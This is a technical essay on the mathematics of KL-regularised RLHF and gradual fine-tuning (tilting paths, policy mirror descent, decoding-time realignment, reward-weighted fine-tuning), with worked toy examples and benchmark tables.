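# Gradual fine-tuning of language models as an alternative to optimising a fixed reward in one step

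## What KL-regularised RLHF optimises, and what a gradual method changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to the model it started from. In the standard version, the scoring model, the strength of the penalty and the model from which the penalty measures distance all stay fixed throughout training. Together they determine a single best distribution over answers, and training moves the language model towards it. Gradual fine-tuning, which has no single inventor or settled name, is a loose family of methods that reach a preferred distribution through a series of intermediate ones, each close to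 the one before.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability π(y) for every possible response y. Researchers call this distribution a "policy". *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as reshaping a distribution over complete sequences. The formulas below omit the prompt because they hold for each prompt separately.

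The scores come from a reward model. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, give the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The reward is r(y). A gap of 1 between two rewards means people pick the higher-reward answer about 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The data behind r are noisy, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that annotators in two early RLHF projects agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

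The remaining ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. If π is the model in training and q is a distribution it should match, KL(π‖q) is the reverse KL and KL(q‖π) is the forward KL. If q splits evenly between two good answers, while π gives one of them 99.9% and the other 0.1%, the reverse KL is about 0.69 and the forward KL about 2.76. As π's probability for the second answer falls further towards zero, the reverse KL barely changes, while the forward KL grows without limit. *TMPO* (2026) attributes this to the weights in the sum, because the reverse KL averages over what the model already produces, so an answer it never produces adds nothing.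 Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises the forward KL, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows, and the RLHF penalty is a reverse KL.

Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that these labels apply to models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible enough model reaches the same target by minimising either divergence. For large language models, the shape of the target probably matters more than the direction of the divergence.

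### Why reward alone collapses the distribution

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward, E[r]. A model maximises it by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak et al. stress that neither poor exploration nor a bad reward causes this. Even if the model sampled every possible text and a perfect reward scored them, the optimum would be just as degenerate.

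When answers tie, E[r] is indifferent between them, but training is not. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a stripped-down case in which the model picks one outcome from a list and follows the exact gradient. The log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where a is the advantage, meaning an outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's push is proportional to its own probability. Two equally good answers at 20% and 10% have equal advantages, yet the first gets twice the push, and its lead grows. In a grid world with four equally good best regions, a standard algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. The paper describes the runaway as exponential, which looks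 too strong for tied answers: their advantages shrink toward zero as the average reward approaches the maximum, and the drift slows. The direction of the drift is on firmer ground.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

KL-regularised RLHF maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses from π. The reference model π_ref is usually a copy of the starting model, and β sets how much reward a given departure from it must earn. The optimum takes only a few lines of algebra. Define

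π∗(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses. Taking logs and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π∗(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put that into J, and the π_ref terms cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π∗. So π∗ is the unique optimum, and maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL to π∗. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this result from the non-negativity of KL alone, without calculus. The result requires Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. Physicists know π∗ as the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

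Tilting turns π_ref into π∗ by multiplying each response's probability by exp(a × reward), where the tilt level a is 1/β, and then renormalising. A toy example with three responses shows how strongly β affects the outcome.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | 0.4% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | 8% |
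| C | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% |

GX-Chen and colleagues get most of their results from the ratio of two responses' probabilities, because Z drops out of it:

log(π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy with β = 0.001, a common setting, makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With a penalty this weak, the optimum is still well defined but close to the collapse that the penalty was meant to prevent.

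If the two rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio is the same as in the reference model for every β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that as β goes to zero, the probability moves to the highest reward level, but answers within that level keep their proportions from the reference model. A rare correct answer therefore stays rare next to a common correct one. Splitting the tilt into many small steps with the same reward doesn't change this, since every step multiplies both answers' probabilities by the same factor.

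Tilting also cannot raise the probability of a response above zero if the reference model gives it zero probability. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, and a run that samples a few million responses will never produce such a sequence.

All of this depends on the penalty being a reverse KL. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than every reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this belongs to a different family of distributions from the reverse-KL optimum, and that optimising the reward with a forward-KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target.

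### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π∗ has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak and his co-authors treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, and π∗ as the posterior. In an example in their appendix, r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, so π∗ is the distribution of the original model's texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. RLHF is then a form of variational inference, because it searches the distributions that a neural network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

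In practice, it helps to separate choosing a target from approximating it. A run can go wrong because π∗ was a bad target or because training never got near it, and the two faults need different repairs. Reinforcement learning is also only one way to approximate π∗. Jiao and colleagues prove that a sampling scheme can do so without any training. The scheme draws N responses from the reference model and picks one at random with weights exp(r/β). As N grows, the distribution of the pick converges to π∗.

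One can accept the algebra and still doubt the Bayesian interpretation. Someone who trusts the reward and wants the single best answer has no use for a posterior. For them the KL penalty is a practical measure that keeps the samples varied and stops the model from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Treating the starting model as a prior is justified only if the reward is unreliable, or if a spread of human-like text is itself part of the goal. In real RLHF, unlike in the simple example, a reward fitted to comparisons gives the odds between two answers, not the probability that one answer is acceptable, so β remains a free choice. Korbak and his co-authors concede that their view gives little guidance on such settings. It also doesn't explain why, in one large set of RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting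 model.

### What "one-shot" means

A method is one-shot if r, β and π_ref stay fixed, because those three determine π∗ regardless of the number of gradient steps. The usual RLHF algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes thousands of steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 256,000 sampled responses in minibatches of 64, or about 4,000 updates for one pass. InstructGPT's KL penalty was measured against the supervised starting models throughout. The settings in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) give roughly 7,800 updates.

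PPO has a second, moving anchor. It clips each update so that token probabilities stay near those of the model that generated the current batch. Clipping does not appear in J, so it does not change π∗. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that it can still do harm, because the model has to stay close to both anchors and the region that satisfies both shrinks as training moves away from the start. On their account, a run may stop well short of π∗.

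A gradual method sets targets for the intermediate models. Any PPO run also passes through thousands of intermediate models, but nobody chooses them in advance, and a model taken from a run stopped early is not guaranteed to be the optimum for any β.

One-shot training also doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula for π∗ to derive a supervised loss on comparison pairs, and *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (2025) weights supervised examples by their exponentiated reward. Both methods are meant to reach the same fixed optimum as PPO.

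Actual training runs don't always match the definition. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used no KL penalty on two programming-related tasks, so the objective was reward alone. On story generation it used β = 0.001, because Llama models trained unstably without a penalty. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, also used 0.001, but it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so it was not one-shot by the definition here. When a method is reported to beat "standard RLHF", the baseline could be any of these setups, so its settings are worth checking.

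### Four things a gradual method can change

A gradual method most directly changes the intermediate targets. It raises the tilt level from zero in steps, and each step starts from the model that the last one produced. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this for diffusion models, which generate by removing noise, and needs only reward values, not the reward's gradient. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) does something similar for language models that fill in masked tokens, fine-tuning from level a to a slightly higher level a + h. The last three columns of the toy table form a short path of this kind, with tilt levels 1, 2 and 4. If every step were exact, the path would end at the same π∗ as a single jump, so any advantage must come from reducing the errors that real training makes on large jumps.

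A method can instead move the reference model. DeepSeek-R1 did this in occasional jumps, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model as its anchor, and He and colleagues blend the starting model with the current one. Resetting the reference weakens the penalty as measured from the starting model, even if β stays the same. If each round reaches its optimum with the same reward, three rounds at β = 1 end exactly where one round at β = 1/3 would.

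*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a cycle that developers can repeat, gathering more data and improving the reward model each time. Later rounds then tilt the distribution by a different reward r, so the final distribution may be one that no single tilt by the original reward could produce.

All three of these changes can work by reweighting, which changes the probabilities of the possible responses but not the responses themselves. A method can instead shift each sample a little toward something better. With continuous data such as images, the shift can follow the score, the gradient of log probability with respect to the data. Text can't be shifted by such small amounts, so methods for text need a substitute, such as ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring sequences. A method can combine several of these changes.

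### Two sources of confusion

Papers in this area use "trajectory" for unrelated things. For Sinha and colleagues, it is the series of actions that leads to one outcome. In TMPO, it is the series of sampling steps by which a diffusion model makes one output. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) refines generation steps to approximate π∗ without retraining the model. A training trajectory, by contrast, is the series of models that a training run passes through. Discrete Tilt Matching uses separate symbols for the two, with t for progress from masked to finished text and a for the tilt level across training. "Path" here always means the sequence of output distributions that a model passes through in training. Training can be one-shot or gradual whether the model writes from left to right or needs hundreds of steps to generate each response.

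*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a small change to supervised fine-tuning that multiplies the loss on each token of a demonstration by the probability the model currently gives that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the ordinary supervised gradient behaves like a reinforcement-learning gradient with a hidden weight of one over that probability. The weight becomes very large on tokens the model gives low probability, and the multiplication cancels it. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0. DFT is called dynamic because the multipliers change as the model learns, but it isn't a gradual method, because the demonstrations stay fixed and it has no reference model or sequence of targets.

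## Choosing the path from the starting model to the target

With exact training, raising the tilt in stages produces the same model as raising it in one step. Each intermediate model is also the optimum of ordinary KL-regularised RLHF with a stronger KL penalty than the target's.

These models make up the tilting path, which has one for every tilt level a:

π_a(y) = π_0(y) exp(a r(y)) / Z_a

Here π_0 is both the starting model and the reference model, and Z_a is the normalising constant, as before. The target of one-shot RLHF with penalty β is the model at level 1/β. The table shows the three responses from the earlier example at points along the path, along with the expected reward and the KL divergence in natural-log units.

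| Tilt level a | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% | 1.91 | 2.54 |

The same gain in expected reward requires a larger increase in KL further along the path. Going from level 0 to level 1 raises the expected reward by 0.46 and the KL by 0.25, while going from level 2 to level 4 raises them by 0.52 and 1.43. Differentiating the last two columns gives the exact rule that, at level a, a small gain in expected reward increases the KL by a times that gain.

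No other distribution gets a higher expected reward than π_a at the same KL from the starting model, because π_a maximises E[r] − KL/a. For example, a blend that sends each prompt to the level-4 model with probability 0.66, and otherwise to the starting model, has the same expected reward as level 2, but its KL is 1.23 instead of 1.11. The tilting path is therefore the obvious choice for anyone who cares only about measured reward and KL. Whether it is also the best choice for real quality depends on how far the reward can be trusted.

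### Many steps, one endpoint

Policy mirror descent follows the path in steps. If π_t is the latest model and η is the step size, the next model maximises

E[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

This is the usual RLHF objective with π_t as the reference model and 1/η as the penalty, so the solution is again a tilt:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η r(y))

A second step multiplies by exp(η r(y)) again, and the exponents add. After T steps, the model's probability of y is proportional to π_0(y) exp(Tη r(y)). This is the point a = Tη on the path and the one-shot optimum for β = 1/(Tη). Four steps of size 1, eight of size 0.5 and one of size 4 all lead to the bottom row of the table. The endpoint depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so the steps needn't be equal.

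A developer could instead keep π_0 as the reference model and raise the tilt by lowering the penalty from 1/η to 1/(2η), then 1/(3η), and so on. With exact steps, this produces the same models in the same order as moving the reference model, so the two methods are equivalent in the ideal case. The same arithmetic applies to diffusion models. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the ideal update of one such method, DiffusionNFT, tilts the previous model by 2/β, so the tilt accumulates as the reference is repeatedly updated.

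Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat the exact steps as the ideal that practical algorithms approximate, and bound how fast those steps improve the reward. For a single prompt, the expected reward after T steps falls short of the maximum by at most log(1/p)/(Tη), where p is the starting model's probability of a top-scoring response. In the example, p is 5%, so the shortfall at level 4 is at most 0.75, and the true shortfall is 0.09. The bound is loose late on the path because the gap closes exponentially once the distribution gets near the optimum, as Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024) prove in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*.

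### The continuous version

Taking logs of one exact step gives

log π_{t+1}(y) − log π_t(y) = η r(y) − log E[exp(η r)]

where the expectation is over responses from π_t. For small η, the last term is close to η E[r]. Dividing by η and letting η shrink to zero leaves

d/da log π_a(y) = r(y) − E[r]

This is the Fisher–Rao gradient flow. Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023), in *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, derive it the same way for the harder case of a long series of decisions. The flow is named after the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how far a distribution has moved. Under this metric, a small change v(y) in the probabilities has squared length Σ v(y)²/π(y), so moving one percentage point onto a rare response is a bigger change than moving it onto a common one. In the example's starting model, a one-point change in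 the probability of C adds 14 times as much to the squared length as the same change for A. The flow is steepest ascent on expected reward under this metric. Small KL-penalised steps follow it because the KL divergence between two neighbouring distributions is about half the squared length.

According to the equation, a response gains probability while its reward is above the current average and loses probability once the average passes its reward. B's reward is 1, and the average starts at 0.35 and reaches 1 at a ≈ 1.32, so B's probability rises to a peak of 40% there and then falls. B is the most likely response between a ≈ 1.03 and a ≈ 1.61, but not at the start or the end, so an intermediate model is not just a weaker version of the final one. If C's high score is a mistake and C is really as bad as A, then true quality equals B's probability, which peaks at a ≈ 1.32 while the measured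 reward keeps rising.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) starts from the same exponential form. An energy-based model gives each outcome a probability that falls exponentially with its "energy". Here the energy is the negative reward, with the starting model as the baseline. The paper shows that expected reward rises along the path at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so it rises quickly while the model still produces a mix of good and bad responses and slowly when nearly all of them score the same.

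If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the log-odds of a correct answer rise by exactly a. A model that starts at 1% accuracy reaches 50% at a ≈ 4.6 and 99% at a ≈ 9.2. Tan and Hong also prove that, in this case, the KL divergence from the target to any model on the path equals the divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the two models' accuracies. Their formula linking accuracy to entropy (the spread of the distribution) is less well justified, because it assumes a target accuracy of 1, which no finite tilt can reach if the starting model is imperfect.

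Under exact tilting, entropy can rise before it falls. In the example, it rises from 0.75 to 1.06 at level 1, then drops to 0.31 at level 4. Entropy rises at first if higher-reward options tend to start with lower probability (Liu, 2026, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*).

The variance rule also helps explain the square-root pattern that the Bayesian reading left unexplained. For a small tilt a, expected reward rises by about aV, where V is the reward's variance under the starting model, and the KL divergence is about a²V/2. Eliminating a gives a gain of roughly √(2V × KL). If the rewards follow a bell curve under the starting model, the relation is exact along the whole path. Almost any smooth route that raises reward would show a square-root relation at first, so finding one in experiments doesn't establish that real training follows the tilting path.

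### What the KL penalty does to the flow

Without a penalty, the flow in the example never settles and moves ever closer to producing only C. Adding the RLHF penalty amounts to subtracting β log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)) from the reward. With t for training time, the flow becomes

d/dt log π_t(y) = r(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)) − c_t

where c_t is the same for every response and keeps the total probability at one. Write u(y) for log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)), which is zero at the start. Then du/dt = r − βu − c_t. Multiplying by exp(βt) and integrating gives the solution, which Tan and Hong also report:

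log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)) = r(y) (1 − exp(−βt))/β + constant

The right-hand side is a tilt of the starting model by a = (1 − exp(−βt))/β, so the penalised flow passes through the same models as the unpenalised one, for which a = t. The penalty slows the flow and keeps a below 1/β, which it approaches as t grows. With β = 0.5 the limit is 2, and a reaches 1 at t ≈ 1.4 and 1.9 at t ≈ 6. Without a penalty, a reaches those values at t = 1 and t = 1.9 and keeps increasing.

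Training with β = 0.5 until the model stops changing then gives the level-2 model, and so does training with no penalty and stopping at t = 2. Müller and colleagues prove more generally that the unpenalised flow at time t is the optimum of the KL-regularised problem with penalty 1/t. In this ideal setting, choosing the penalty and choosing when to stop both amount to choosing a. PPO doesn't follow the flow exactly, so only measurement can show how close the two methods come in practice.

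The formula also suggests that very weak penalties have almost no effect. At β = 0.001 the limit is a = 1,000. With a correct-or-wrong reward, a model that starts at 1% accuracy passes 99.99% by level 14, and the penalty delays this by less than 1%. In such a run, the length of training determines the tilt, even though a penalty is applied.

### Previewing other penalties without retraining

Two models on the path are enough to reconstruct the rest. If one is the starting model and the other is at level a, then the model at level λa satisfies

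log π_{λa}(y) = (1 − λ) log π_0(y) + λ log π_a(y) + constant

Values of λ between 0 and 1 give the models between the two, and λ = 2 doubles the tilt, which is the same as halving β. We can compute the level-2 row of the table from the rows above it, without using the reward, by squaring the level-1 probabilities, dividing by the starting ones and renormalising.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to preview other penalty strengths without retraining. The exact formula needs a sum over every possible response, which is out of reach for text, so their method, DeRa, works one token at a time. It runs both models on the text so far, takes the scores that each gives to every possible next token (the logits), and samples the next token from

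softmax(λ h_trained + (1 − λ) h_start)

where h stands for the logits and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

This is exact for single-token responses. For longer ones it is an approximation, because the right probability for a token depends on how the heavier tilt would affect all the possible continuations. Suppose the starting model picks X or Y as its first token with equal probability. After X the reward is always 1, and after Y it is 0 or 2 with equal probability. At level 1, the exact model picks Y 61% of the time. At level 4 it should pick Y 96% of the time, since only Y can lead to a reward of 2, but extrapolating from the starting model and the level 1 model gives only 85%. Interpolating between them is fairly safe here. At level 0.5, the mixture gives 55% and the exact answer is 53%. A second source of error is that the trained model is never exactly at level a, and the mixture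 multiplies any error in its log probabilities by λ.

The experiments are more encouraging than this example. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, previewed penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained the model at those settings. A larger language model judged the summaries for 1,000 posts. The previews and the retrained models broadly agreed, even at λ = 10, and both indicated that a penalty below 0.1 would work better. Some other models did poorly at high λ. A 7-billion-parameter chat model began to lose coherence at λ = 10, and a model meant to rewrite lists of arguments as prose copied them word for word at λ = 5. Such failures are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison, because the true optimum at a very weak penalty might be just as bad.

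DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so its developers suggest using it to find promising penalties and then retraining only with those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the same token-level approximation. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the mixture at each denoising step of a diffusion model, which is also an approximation, and reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1.

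### What breaks the equivalence

Gradual and one-shot training can give different results for four reasons: finite samples, models that can't represent the exact tilt, imperfect optimisation, and feedback that changes during training. A developer can look for the effects of the first three by comparing the trained model with the path, where log(π_a(y)/π_0(y)) is linear in the reward with slope a. To do this, the developer samples several responses to the same prompt, computes how much training changed the log probability of each, and plots the change against the reward. The slope estimates the tilt level, and the scatter around the line shows how far the model is from the path.

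Even in the small example, a batch of 20 responses from the starting model contains no C about 36% of the time, and such a batch gives no evidence that C scores well. Small steps can make C more common before the heavy tilting begins, but they require more rounds of sampling.

The second problem is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the ideal flow treats each prompt separately. Liu studies a simplified model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In this model, training shifts probability between strategies that all prompts share. For example, two strategies might start out equally likely, with the first solving three of four prompts and the second solving only the fourth. Tilting by average success with a = 2 raises the overall success rate from 50% to 62%, but success on the fourth prompt falls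 from 50% to 27%. Liu proves that success would not fall on any prompt if each had its own policy and followed the full gradient flow. Real models presumably lie between fully shared strategies and fully separate policies.

The path also depends on the update rule. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits doesn't follow the Fisher–Rao flow, because it also scales each response's push by the response's own probability, as in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. At the start of the three-response example, the flow raises the log-ratio of C to B at a rate of 1, while ordinary gradient ascent lowers it at a rate of 0.08, so the best response initially becomes less likely relative to the second best. Huang and colleagues construct a case where this effect makes the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*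 (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a similar feedback loop in diffusion language models, where generation paths that are sampled more often during training get more of the positive updates.

Other work puts the standard algorithms closer to the path. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) interprets the updates of PPO, GRPO and their predecessor TRPO as discrete versions of the Fisher–Rao flow, and treats the penalty towards a fixed reference model as a separate term. Liu calculates that an idealised GRPO stays extremely close to an exact tilt. These results don't contradict the previous ones, because the two sets describe different idealised updates. It is an open question which set better describes a large network with shared parameters and a modern optimiser.

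Kerimkulov and colleagues prove that a flow with inexact gradients still converges exponentially, up to a term that depends on the size of the error. For discrete steps, the guarantee from Huang and colleagues requires each step to land close to its exact target. Dividing the path into more steps makes this requirement stricter, because the permitted error shrinks slightly faster than 1/T² as the number of steps, T, grows. This is a sufficient condition, so training may tolerate larger errors.

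*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the equivalence. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model, and graded the results with a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. One run had a fixed reference model and β = 0.06. The other had β = 0.3 and reset the reference to the latest model every 200 steps. After about 1,200 steps, the two should have reached roughly the same tilt. They scored similarly on the training reward, but the run with resets scored clearly higher on the gold reward. Two models on the same tilting path with the same expected reward would be identical, so at least one of these had left the path.

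Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference model and lowered β in stages, which gives every stage the same ideal target as the resets. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as the resets. The outcome evidently depends on how a run moves from one target to the next, as well as on the targets themselves.

Changing the feedback breaks the equivalence even when every step is exact. Suppose a first step of size 1 uses the original rewards, and people then lower C's reward from 2 to 0 after seeing the new model's output. A second step of size 1 with the corrected rewards leaves A at 24%, B at 63% and C at 13%. Tilting by the original rewards alone could not produce this distribution, because it never raises B above 40%. A one-shot run with β = 0.5 and the average of the two sets of rewards would produce it, but nobody could have computed that average before seeing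 the first step's output.

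## Choosing the step size: when many small steps beat one

If updates were exact, one large step and many small ones would be equivalent. Small steps are useful only because real training relies on samples and follows gradients. A batch sampled from the starting model may contain almost no information about a distant target, and gradient ascent may make the best responses extremely rare along the way.

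### Training on one batch of samples

The most direct way to reach the one-shot target is to sample from the reference model once, score the samples, and fine-tune on them with more weight on the better ones. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, worked out what the weights have to be. A model trained this way fits the distribution proportional to q(y)w(y), where q is the distribution that produced the samples and w(y) is the weight. If the samples come from the reference model, this product gives π∗ only when

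w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

apart from a constant factor for each prompt. Their method, BOLT (Boltzmann-Targeted SFT), draws N responses to each prompt, estimates Z as the average of exp(r/β) over them, and then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning for several epochs. This minimises the forward KL to π∗ instead of the reverse KL, with the same target.

Weights that look similar can lead to quite different targets. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right half the time. With β = 1, π∗ is right 73% of the time. Weighting each response by its raw reward instead removes all the wrong answers, which gives the target for β = 0.

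Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so a bad estimate of Z changes how much the prompt counts in training but not the odds between its responses. When all N responses score the same, every weight is 1, so BOLT trains the model to imitate its own answers, even if all of them are wrong.

### What a batch can miss

BOLT can only reweight the responses it has. If S is the set of stored responses, then a model confined to S falls short of the maximum of J by at least

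β log(1/π∗(S))

This follows because any model π falls short of the maximum J by β KL(π‖π∗), and the closest model to π∗ within S is π∗ restricted to S and renormalised. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, a batch that happens to contain no C covers only 9% of the target's probability. The shortfall is then about 0.61, nearly half of the maximum J of 1.27, and more epochs on the same batch can't reduce it.

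The theorem covers only models that put all their probability on stored responses. A real language model must also give probability to texts it wasn't trained on, because eight stored answers are a tiny fraction of the ways to write a correct solution. The formula is more useful as a warning about missing kinds of answer than as a way to compute a value for a real run.

Avoiding such a miss takes more samples when good responses are rarer. If 1% of responses are correct, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, however small the tilt is.

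### Effective sample size

Even a batch that contains good responses may say little about the target if a few of them carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this. For weights w₁, …, w_N it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals N when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single response dominates. For large batches, the effective fraction of the samples approaches 1/E[w²], with w normalised to average 1.

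Suppose each response is rewarded only as correct or wrong, and the reference model is correct with probability p and the target with probability s. Each correct response then has weight s/p, and correct responses make up a fraction p of the batch, so they contribute s²/p to E[w²]. If p is 1% and s is 90%, that contribution is 0.81/0.01 = 81. The effective sample size is therefore at most 1/81 of the number of samples, and 100 effective samples require about 8,100 real ones.

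Smaller steps spread the weight more evenly. In the three-response example, a single jump to a = 4 has a much lower effective sample size than any of the four unit steps that cover the same distance.

| Step | Effective share of the samples |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 in one jump | 6% |
| 0 to 1 | 58% |
| 1 to 2 | 61% |
| 2 to 3 | 78% |
| 3 to 4 | 91% |

Shu and colleagues suggest comparing step sizes with a rough measure, the number of rounds multiplied by the number of draws per effective sample. By this measure, raising the pass rate from 1% to 90% in a single step takes 81 draws. Four equal steps, passing through 5%, 23% and 62%, take about 6 draws in total if we recompute the pass rate at each round. Three or five steps need slightly more draws than four.

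These figures make small steps look better than they are. The step from 1% to 5% has an effective sample size of 85%, so 118 draws are enough for 100 effective samples. But there is a 31% chance that none of those 118 responses is correct. A high effective sample size means that the weights are even, and they are also even when the batch contains no correct responses to upweight.

The other problem is that errors carry over between rounds. Suppose a developer has 2,000 samples for the three-response example and refits all three probabilities from scratch at every round. One jump uses all 2,000 samples from the starting model, about 100 of which are C, and estimates the final odds of C to B with a standard error of roughly 11%. Four rounds of 500 samples each give a standard error of about 29%, because each round adds its own sampling noise to the error from earlier rounds. The single jump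 is more accurate here, despite its 6%.

This happens because the example has only three possible responses, so a hundred copies of C are plenty. When a language model is sampled, nearly every response is different, so a low effective sample size means the new model learns from only a handful of texts. This makes the case for small steps stronger. I know of no general formula for when they become better than one large step, but it presumably depends on how well the model generalises.

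### What fresh samples can and cannot fix

Refreshing the sampler means drawing the next batch from the latest model, which also becomes the new reference model. If each round is exact, this is policy mirror descent, and good responses become more common with each batch. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, exact refreshing is always more likely to find a good response than sampling from the starting model throughout. If the starting model has a 1% pass rate, 32 samples from it contain a correct answer 28% of the time, compared with 90% for four rounds of eight samples with an exact unit tilt after each round.

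That comparison depends heavily on the assumption of exact updates. Eight samples at a 1% pass rate contain no correct answer 92% of the time, and such a batch gives the model no information about which answers to prefer. An exact update would raise the pass rate anyway, but a real one can do so only if the model learns something from other prompts or from partial credit. Without either, the pass rate would stay at 1% until the first success, and four rounds of eight samples would do no better than the original 28%. Shu and colleagues allow for this with a version of the bound that subtracts each round's departure from the exact update.

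Refreshing helps when coverage is weak and the model can generalise from the successes it finds. It can't help when coverage is zero, because tilting multiplies existing probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. That case needs a better starting model, demonstrations, or some other way of finding good answers.

The experiments with BOLT used Qwen models on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval), with 8 and 16 responses per prompt. GRPO was the best of the other methods in all four comparisons. The figures are percentages correct at each run's best checkpoint.

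| Task and model | Start | GRPO | BOLT, one batch | BOLT, refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 48.3 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 92.0 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.4 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 |

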